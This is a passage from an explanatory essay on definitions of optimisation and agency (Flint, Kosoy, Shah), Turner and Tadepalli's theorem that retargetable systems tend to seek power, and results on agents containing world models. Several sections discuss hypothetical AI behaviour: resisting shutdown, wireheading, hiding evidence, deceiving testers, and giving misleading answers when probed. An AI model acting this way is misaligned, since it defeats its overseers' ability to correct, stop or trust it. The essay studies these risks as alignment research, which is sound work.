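The trading experiments are more useful for that question. They show that an agent with clear instructions can be an optimising system, at least in a simple setting. GPT-5.1 kept to its goal under pressure and recovered from another model's mistakes, while most of the other agents had a smaller basin and a bad record could push them out of it. The post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that the systems able to reach distant goals in a surprising world are mostly those that keep turning back towards a target, which is a reason to expect better recovery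 in future. The improvement between the two trading studies fits this prediction. However, Arike and colleagues tested models from 2024, Hägele and colleagues used those available in summer 2025, and the newest model Menon and colleagues tested is also from 2025, so none of these results directly measures the robustness of the leading agents of autumn 2026.

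## Does the definition capture what makes AI dangerous?

Experiments like the trading simulations can show that an AI agent is an optimising system. How worrying that is depends on how much optimising systems and dangerous systems overlap. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint claims that optimising systems deserve special attention because they could reshape the world. He also places them between two classes of system discussed by other writers, and suggests that starting with optimising systems avoids some well-known puzzles about agents.

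The larger class comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's work on "Comprehensive AI Services". In Flint's summary, Drexler points out that the most economically important AI systems were not built as agents, and that agents are only a tiny fraction of the intelligent systems people could build. A program that recognises faces is an AI system in this sense, but Flint doesn't count it as an optimising system. A tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, and a robot whose goal is to move a ball somewhere is both. Flint concludes that there are fewer optimising systems than AI services, but more optimising systems than goal-directed agents.

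The puzzles come from Garrabrant and Demski's "Embedded Agency". Theories that separate an agent from its environment often assume that its thinking affects the world only through its actions. Such an agent can plan to move a chair but not to improve its own reasoning, which isn't part of the world it plans about. In another puzzle, an agent made of ordinary matter might work out from the laws of physics that it will turn left. To choose sensibly, it also has to ask what would happen if it turned right, which it has just shown to be impossible. Flint suggests that theorists run into these puzzles because they start from an "optimiser" that acts on the world from outside, and he hopes that starting from the whole system will avoid them.

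### Optimisation plus learning

Besides arguing that an optimising system is just an attractor, Kosoy objects that Flint's definition leaves out learning, an essential property of AI. Kosoy describes agency as optimisation plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing at the start which one it is in.

Suppose a machine has two levers. In one world the left lever always pays a coin and the right lever pays nothing, while in the other world the payouts are reversed. The table shows how many coins three policies earn from 100 pulls.

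| Policy | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the left lever | 100 | 0 |
| Toss a coin before every pull | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| Start with the left lever, and switch whenever a pull pays nothing | 100 | 99 |

The first policy is perfect in one world and useless in the other. The third loses only one coin finding out which world it is in. Its rule never changes, so learning in this sense doesn't require a system to rewrite its own program, only to remember which lever to pull next.

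Evidence is usually less clear than this. If the good lever paid 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, a single pull would mislead the agent one time in ten. If the agent pulled the same lever three times and went by the majority, it would be wrong less than 3% of the time, but it might waste more pulls on the bad lever.

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that gives credit for succeeding in many worlds:

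Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to be at most 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

If the two lever worlds are equally complex and have weight w, they add 1.00w to the score of an agent that always pulls left or one that tosses a coin, and 1.99w to the learner's. If the second world took three more bits to describe, it would have an eighth of the weight, and the learner's total would be about 1.12w, compared with 1.00w for always pulling left. Learning therefore raises the score most when several worlds are about equally simple. Nobody can calculate the full sum, because no program can find K for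 every environment, but the formula shows that success in one world isn't enough for a high score.

Kosoy sees the same idea in reinforcement learning theory, in Kosoy's own definition of intelligence, and in what Yudkowsky calls "cross-domain" ability. A footnote to the review sets aside the complication of traps. For example, if the wrong lever electrocuted whoever pulled it, no policy that had to choose a lever would be guaranteed to do well in both worlds, however good it was at learning.

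### Pandemics, vacuum bubbles and a warming planet

Kosoy thinks the definition needs to include learning to separate AI risk from other dangers. Without it, several very different dangers would also count as "optimisation risk". Bacteria tend towards infecting more hosts, and runaway global warming tends towards higher temperatures. Some physicists have discussed whether a particle accelerator could trigger vacuum decay, in which a bubble of a more stable kind of empty space would form and destroy everything in its path. The bubble would tend towards filling more and more of the universe, and hardly anything could stop it.

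Each of these dangers may have a point after which the world tends towards disaster by itself, so it is better to keep the world out of the basin than to try to push it back. But that advice is very general. Doctors fight an epidemic with vaccines and isolation, and neither would help against a vacuum bubble. A developer who wants to know whether an AI will deceive its testers can learn very little from either case.

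Bacteria complicate Kosoy's boundary a little. Suppose a large population contains a few cells that resist one antibiotic and a few that resist another. Whichever of the two drugs a doctor uses, the cells that resist it survive and multiply, and the population recovers. Like the agent with the levers, the population succeeds in either world without "knowing" in advance which one it is in. A capable AI differs mainly in the range of situations it can handle. Selection can prepare bacteria for various drugs, but they can't find the laboratory and interfere with its research. Learning therefore separates AI very clearly from vacuum bubbles, but less clearly from living things.

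### Is there anything between a service and an agent?

Kosoy also asks for an example of an AI system that optimises but is not an agent. Flint's example of an optimising system that is not an agent is a tree, which isn't an AI system. The researcher at Johns Hopkins noticed that nearly any control system meets Flint's definition, so if all optimising systems were AI systems, we would have to count thermostats as AI.

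A thermostat lacks learning in Kosoy's sense. It works in many rooms and kinds of weather, but if an electrician wired it backwards, so that the signal for "heat" switched on the cooling, it would keep making a cold room colder. A controller that learned would detect that the temperature was moving the wrong way and reverse its signals. The square-root program doesn't learn either, because its objective function is written into it and there is nothing about its surroundings for it to learn. Both are optimising systems with little agency, but few people would call either one AI.

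A chess program is a better candidate. It is clearly AI, and together with a weak opponent it forms a system that tends towards a win. If someone secretly changed the way knights move, an ordinary chess program would keep planning by the old rules. So if agency requires learning, Flint's middle class contains an AI system. But Flint paid attention to the class because of its power to reshape the world, which a chess program lacks.

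Kosoy agrees with Flint that many dangerous systems will not have been designed as agents. Kosoy thinks this is because agency can arise unintentionally, and is hard to avoid in a system powerful enough for "pivotal acts", meaning actions that decisively change humanity's prospects. Dovetail's *Optimization* also describes agents as especially dangerous, and adds that not all optimisation is dangerous.

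The disagreement is partly about what people will be able to build. Flint's middle class would matter a lot if an AI could transform industry or win a war by following rules written in advance. That seems unlikely for any task in which people respond in new ways, because the rules would soon stop fitting the situation.

### What happens to embedded agency?

Flint proposes starting from optimising systems to avoid the puzzles about embedded agents. Kosoy replies that this discards the important problem along with the puzzles, because arguably the whole difficulty is to define learning without separating the agent from the physical world.

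The levers show why this is difficult. To show that the third policy learns, we put the same agent into two different worlds and compared the results. We could do this only because we had separated the agent from the machine. A real agent's memory is part of the world it lives in. If we remove the separation, as Flint does, it is no longer obvious what "the same agent in a different world" means, and without that comparison we can't say what the agent learned. Flint's definition avoids the separation by not mentioning agents, but it doesn't explain how a physical thing without a sharp boundary can learn. Kosoy had worked on this problem shortly before writing the review, and had not found the concept of an optimising system very helpful.

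Kosoy's criticism applies to only part of Flint's proposal. Someone who wants to know whether a factory will recover from a fire can treat the managers and machines as one system, without a theory of learning. But the puzzles in "Embedded Agency" are about how an agent should reason and choose, and looking at the agent from outside doesn't help solve them.

### Could learning be a kind of robustness?

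A defender of Flint could reply that the unknown world belongs in the configuration space. The state of the whole system then includes both which lever gives the reward and which lever the agent will pull next, so there are four possible states. The switching rule moves the system between them as follows.

| Lever that pays | Lever the agent will pull | After one pull |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | No change |
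| Left | Right | Agent changes to left |
| Right | Left | Agent changes to right |
| Right | Right | No change |

The target set contains the two states in which the agent will pull the lever that pays. All four states lead to this set, so this is an optimising system, and it scores 1 bit on the measure based on Flint's suggestion. If someone secretly swaps the levers halfway through, the agent loses one coin and then adapts, because its ability to learn which lever pays also makes it robust to the swap.

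Flint's definition also correctly excludes the agent that always pulls left. That agent earns coins if the left lever pays, but nothing moves the system from the losing state to the winning one. Its target set is no smaller than its basin, as with the bottle cap, so it isn't an optimising system. Kosoy's complaint that the definition doesn't capture learning "at all" is therefore too strong, at least for worlds that we can describe as different states of one larger system. Most of what an AI needs to find out fits this description, because facts such as where a door is or what a customer wants are facts about the one physical world we live in. In a reply to Shah, Flint said it was important that an AI should work in a reasonably broad range of environments.

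But the reply counts too many things as learners. A ball rolls to the bottom of whichever valley we drop it in, so if we include the valley's shape in the state, the ball reaches the bottom in many possible worlds with no advance information about which one it is in. Yet it only responds to the slope under it and never uses information from earlier in its path. To distinguish the ball from a learner, we would have to say which part of the system observes, which part remembers and which part acts. That brings back much of the division between agent and environment that Flint wanted to avoid.

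Flint's definition also doesn't account for how long learning takes, unless we add a time limit. An agent that needed a million pulls to change levers would have the same basin and target as a faster one. The definition doesn't weight worlds by their complexity either. Legg and Hutter's formula gives little weight to success in a very complicated environment, whereas a basin either contains a state or doesn't.

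Formal models have usually kept the division between agent and environment. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a 2024 essay, describes a dynamical system with two halves. An agent-like "policy" receives an observation, updates its memory and sends out an action, and then the environment updates its state and sends back the next observation. The environment is unknown, but it belongs to a class of environments that share the same possible states and may follow different laws. This looks like a compromise between Flint and Kosoy, since it uses the language of dynamical systems and also compares one policy across many environments. However, the essay explicitly sets aside embedded agency for now because it seems much harder to formalise.

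### The argument for AI risk without goals

When Flint conceded that his definition was not yet an account of agency, he pointed to a comment by Shah as a promising way to approach it. Shah had tried to restate some central arguments about AI in Flint's terms, beginning with a series of definitions:

- A *task* is an environment together with an interesting target set, such as the states in which somebody has built a chair.
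- An object *solves* the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimising system with that target set.
- It performs well if the system reaches the target quickly and withstands many perturbations.
- Its intelligence is *general* if it solves many different tasks well.

An "optimising AI" is then a program that solves at least one interesting task. Shah noticed that this definition includes accounting software, since an accountant and the right program together form a system that tends towards correct accounts. He suggested also requiring the system to withstand any change in what the human does. Accounting software fails this requirement because the accounts will soon be wrong if the accountant starts entering random numbers.

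Shah builds an argument for AI risk from these definitions. As optimising AIs become more general, people will use them for more economically valuable tasks, and the AIs will withstand more perturbations, possibly including attempts to turn them off. We might therefore end up with a strong optimising system whose target isn't the one we wanted. Most such targets would be bad, because human values are complicated and a target that leaves some of them out can be terrible.

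This version doesn't assume that the AI maximises a utility function or searches for plans, which Shah counts as an advantage. It also lets him restate the argument for mesa-optimisers without mentioning search. People may find it easier, he argues, to write a training algorithm that discovers a general optimising AI than to write the AI directly. "Wireheading", where an AI seizes control of its own reward signal, becomes one rather odd task among many, in which the target is to make the number in a certain memory register as large as possible.

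Other ideas are much harder to express in Flint's framework. *Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches what people want. The framework describes what a system does and doesn't assume that anyone gave it an objective, so Shah found no good translation, which he took as a reason to consider outer alignment less important. *Intent alignment* means that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. Shah couldn't translate that either, but he blamed this on the framework, because it deliberately leaves out motivation, goals and trying.

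Flint tried to translate intent alignment into the terms of his definition. He imagined an AI joining a person who is working towards some goal. The AI is helping if it leaves the target set unchanged and makes the system reach it faster or more robustly. An AI with good intentions but limited abilities might do this in favourable conditions and fail after an unlikely accident. Flint admitted that this translation misses the spirit of intent alignment, which is about looking inside the AI and understanding its goals, and Shah agreed.

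The missing concepts matter in practice. Suppose an AI destroys a company's records. It may have misunderstood an instruction, or it may have been hiding evidence. The resulting state is the same, but a developer would fix a misunderstanding by making instructions clearer, while an attempt to hide evidence would cast doubt on everything else the AI had done. More tests in new situations might reveal which it was, but we would care about the results as evidence of the AI's aims.

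Shah gives an example that creates a problem for capabilities too. He might be able to lock puppies in cages but would refuse, so someone who judged only by his behaviour would conclude that he couldn't. To deal with this, he suggests asking what would happen if the task were specified differently.

The weakest step in Shah's argument is the inference that an AI that withstands obstacles will also withstand an attempt to switch it off. Flint's example of a self-driving car shows that this doesn't follow. The car copes with being moved to another part of the road, but not with changes to critical parts of its computer's memory. Developers could build an AI that is excellent at solving problems and stops at once when someone presses a button. Anyone who claims this is harder than it sounds needs to explain why so many different targets would lead an AI to keep itself running.

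### Why retargetable systems might seek power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give such a reason in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their theorem concerns decision procedures that can be made to produce different outcomes by rearranging their settings. They don't cite Flint, and they use "retargetable" differently from him, but a similar property is central to their argument.

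They begin with a simplified situation from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose he picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them to the three outcomes.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
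| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man survives in four of the six cases because there are two ways to survive and one way to die. Surviving gives him power in the sense that it keeps more options open.

The theorem generalises this counting argument. Let A be one set of outcomes, such as death, and B another, such as survival. Take all the rearrangements of some initial setting, and suppose n ways of rearranging a setting each turn any setting that favours A into one that favours B. If the new settings are all allowed and no two of these conversions produce the same setting, then at least n times as many of the rearranged settings favour B as favour A. The proof matches each setting that favours A with its own n settings that favour B. In the table, swapping the utility of death with that of the cherry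 or the apple converts the two rows that end in death into the four that don't, so n is 2.

The theorem can apply to a procedure that doesn't maximise anything. Suppose Pac-Man rolls a die and goes left, to his death, only on a 1. Each number is a setting, and five of the six lead to survival. A procedure that chooses all three outcomes with equal probability also satisfies the theorem, since survival is always more likely than death. A procedure that always goes left, whatever its settings, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

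The random procedure meets Turner and Tadepalli's condition, but it isn't retargetable in Flint's sense because it has no target for a small change to alter. The thermostat is retargetable in Flint's sense, since a small change can give it a new target temperature. But its settings differ only in temperature, and none of them makes it protect its own power supply, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it. Retargetability becomes worrying when many of the outcomes a system can bring about require it to stay in operation or gain resources.

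Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game set in a temple. Far more of the game's possible screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so a player that could reach any screen and tried to finish on the one with the highest reward would leave the room under most arrangements of the rewards. DQN, a training algorithm from 2015, explores too little for its agents ever to get out. Rearranging the rewards cannot change this, because rewards outside the room never affect the agents' training. Go-Explore, a later method, explores much better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be far more retargetable. They suspect that better training methods are generally more retargetable, since people value a method for being able to teach many different tasks.

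The theorem predicts opposite behaviour depending on what the settings control. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If the rewards are for the moves themselves, then for every arrangement that favours climbing down, at least four favour something else, and the player usually dies. If the rewards are for where the player ends up, most arrangements favour climbing down, because a dead player can't reach the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting over single actions less worrying, but also less useful to developers.

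The theorem's conclusion about "most" settings is based on counting rearrangements of rewards, and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to use them. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and a company that wanted its AI to accept being switched off would look for one of the rarer settings. We can use the theorem to make a prediction only if we assume that developers' choices don't systematically favour those rarer settings, or that developers will be unable to find the safe ones.

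Another gap lies between rewards and goals. Turner argued in the same year that a trained system need not pursue its reward. Turner and Tadepalli therefore only speculate that different reward functions would produce agents with different internal goals. They add that their results would not be worrying if the AI shared human interests. They also say they did not see how to apply the theorem to some more realistic environments, where there are infinitely many states and the agent sees only part of them.

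One could argue in 2022 that AI agents trained by reinforcement learning could not yet learn the complicated behaviour needed to resist their designers. That argument is less reassuring now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, in 2026, although the incident did not test whether agents resist being switched off.

The theorem therefore supports the weak step in Shah's argument but does not prove it. If people can train an AI towards a wide range of distant outcomes, the theorem gives a reason to expect that many of the possible results will include the AI keeping itself running. Neither learning nor a wide basin of attraction gives this reason by itself.

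### Does behaving like an agent require being built like one?

One commenter on Flint's essay doubted that a tree is so different from an agent. A tree grows leaves towards the light and roots towards water, and drops its leaves when the season is about to change, so it must respond to information about its surroundings. The commenter connected this with Garrabrant's open question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Garrabrant wrote a short post about the question in 2019, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. The question matters for AI risk because it is easier to test a system's behaviour than to understand its internals. If success across many situations guaranteed a certain structure, we could infer an AI's internal structure from what it had achieved.

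*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* tentatively describes an agent as having a model of the world that it updates from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of its values that it uses to choose between those actions. The essay asks how well a policy must perform, and for how long, before it has to contain something like these parts.

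An easy test isn't enough, because a policy can pass it by following a simple rule. For example, if it only has to reach the exit of mazes without loops, it can always succeed by following the left-hand wall. Even on harder tests, a policy could be a table that lists the right action for every possible sequence of observations, and it might behave perfectly without having any of the three parts. But the table would be extremely long. With only two possible observations at each step, it would need over a million entries for the twentieth step alone. The essay therefore proposes limiting the length of the policy's description, though too low a limit would also exclude genuine agents. Another option is to test the policy in additional environments for which the table has no entries.

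The hope is to find a formula for the least amount of agent structure an AI model can have, given its size, how long it has run and how well it has done. So far this isn't even a conjecture, because nobody has defined "amount of agent structure". According to the essay, a proof that high performance is possible without any such structure would also be welcome.

Researchers have made more progress on one of the three parts, the model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. Each goal can be a sequence of smaller goals, and its depth is the number of smaller goals in the sequence. The proof shows how to extract this knowledge by giving the agent choices and seeing which it picks.

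Suppose a lever pays a coin with a probability that the agent knows and we don't. The agent can press a red button and aim to get at most k coins from 100 pulls, or press a blue button and aim to get more than k. A capable agent will press the button that gives it the better chance. If the lever pays 30% of the time, the agent should press blue for every k up to 29 and red from 30 onwards. We can work out that the probability is about 30% from where the agent switches, without looking inside it or letting it pull the lever.

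The guarantee becomes stronger as the agent becomes more capable. If P is the true probability of some result, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For a result with a probability of one half and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.24 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. For rare events the guarantee is much weaker. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the possible error at a depth of 101 is nearly five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about it.

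Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

An agent that only has to achieve a goal with its next step is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They also stress that the theorem shows only that the knowledge exists in the agent's policy. It doesn't show that the agent uses the knowledge to plan, so it leaves open whether the agent has the other two parts of the proposed structure.

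The original theorem applies to agents that never choose at random and can see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. Cifuentes shows that agents that choose at random must still learn how their environment works if their failure rate is below one half, although the model we can extract from them is less accurate. One might have expected random choices to reduce the knowledge an agent needs, since a randomised test can identify prime numbers using simpler mathematics than a deterministic one. The new result also requires the agent to succeed at far fewer goals than the original theorem does.

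These theorems are about achieving many goals in one environment, which is closer to retargetability than to learning in Kosoy's sense. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. Such agents must learn which variables affect which others, and this requires strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in a fixed environment.

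Two papers from 2026 come closer to Kosoy's point. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that an agent that does well on average across certain families of tasks must have an internal state that helps predict the future. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that aren't told which environment they are in. They see only their own history, so any knowledge of the environment has to be in their memory.

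The two levers are the simplest case. An agent without memory must pull the left lever with the same probability q every time. It earns a share q of the coins in one world and 1 − q in the other, so in at least one of them it earns no more than half. With one bit of memory, it can earn every coin after the first pull in both worlds. Success in both worlds therefore implies that the agent has some internal memory, though one bit is a very small part of a mind.

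*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns against relying on behaviour alone, because the best poker player may lose with bad cards and systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. The theorems account for bad luck by using probabilities of success. The second problem doesn't affect them because they state only that some knowledge must be present, in whatever form.

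However, they rely on assumptions that leave out much of what people fear about AI. Richens and Cifuentes both assume that the agent can get from any state of its environment to any other, so no mistake is permanent. They also assume that the agent pursues whatever goal it is given. Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could extract a capable agent's model of the world and use it to check whether its plans are safe. But an AI with its own reasons to press the wrong button would give misleading answers, just as Shah's refusal to cage puppies would mislead someone testing what he could do.
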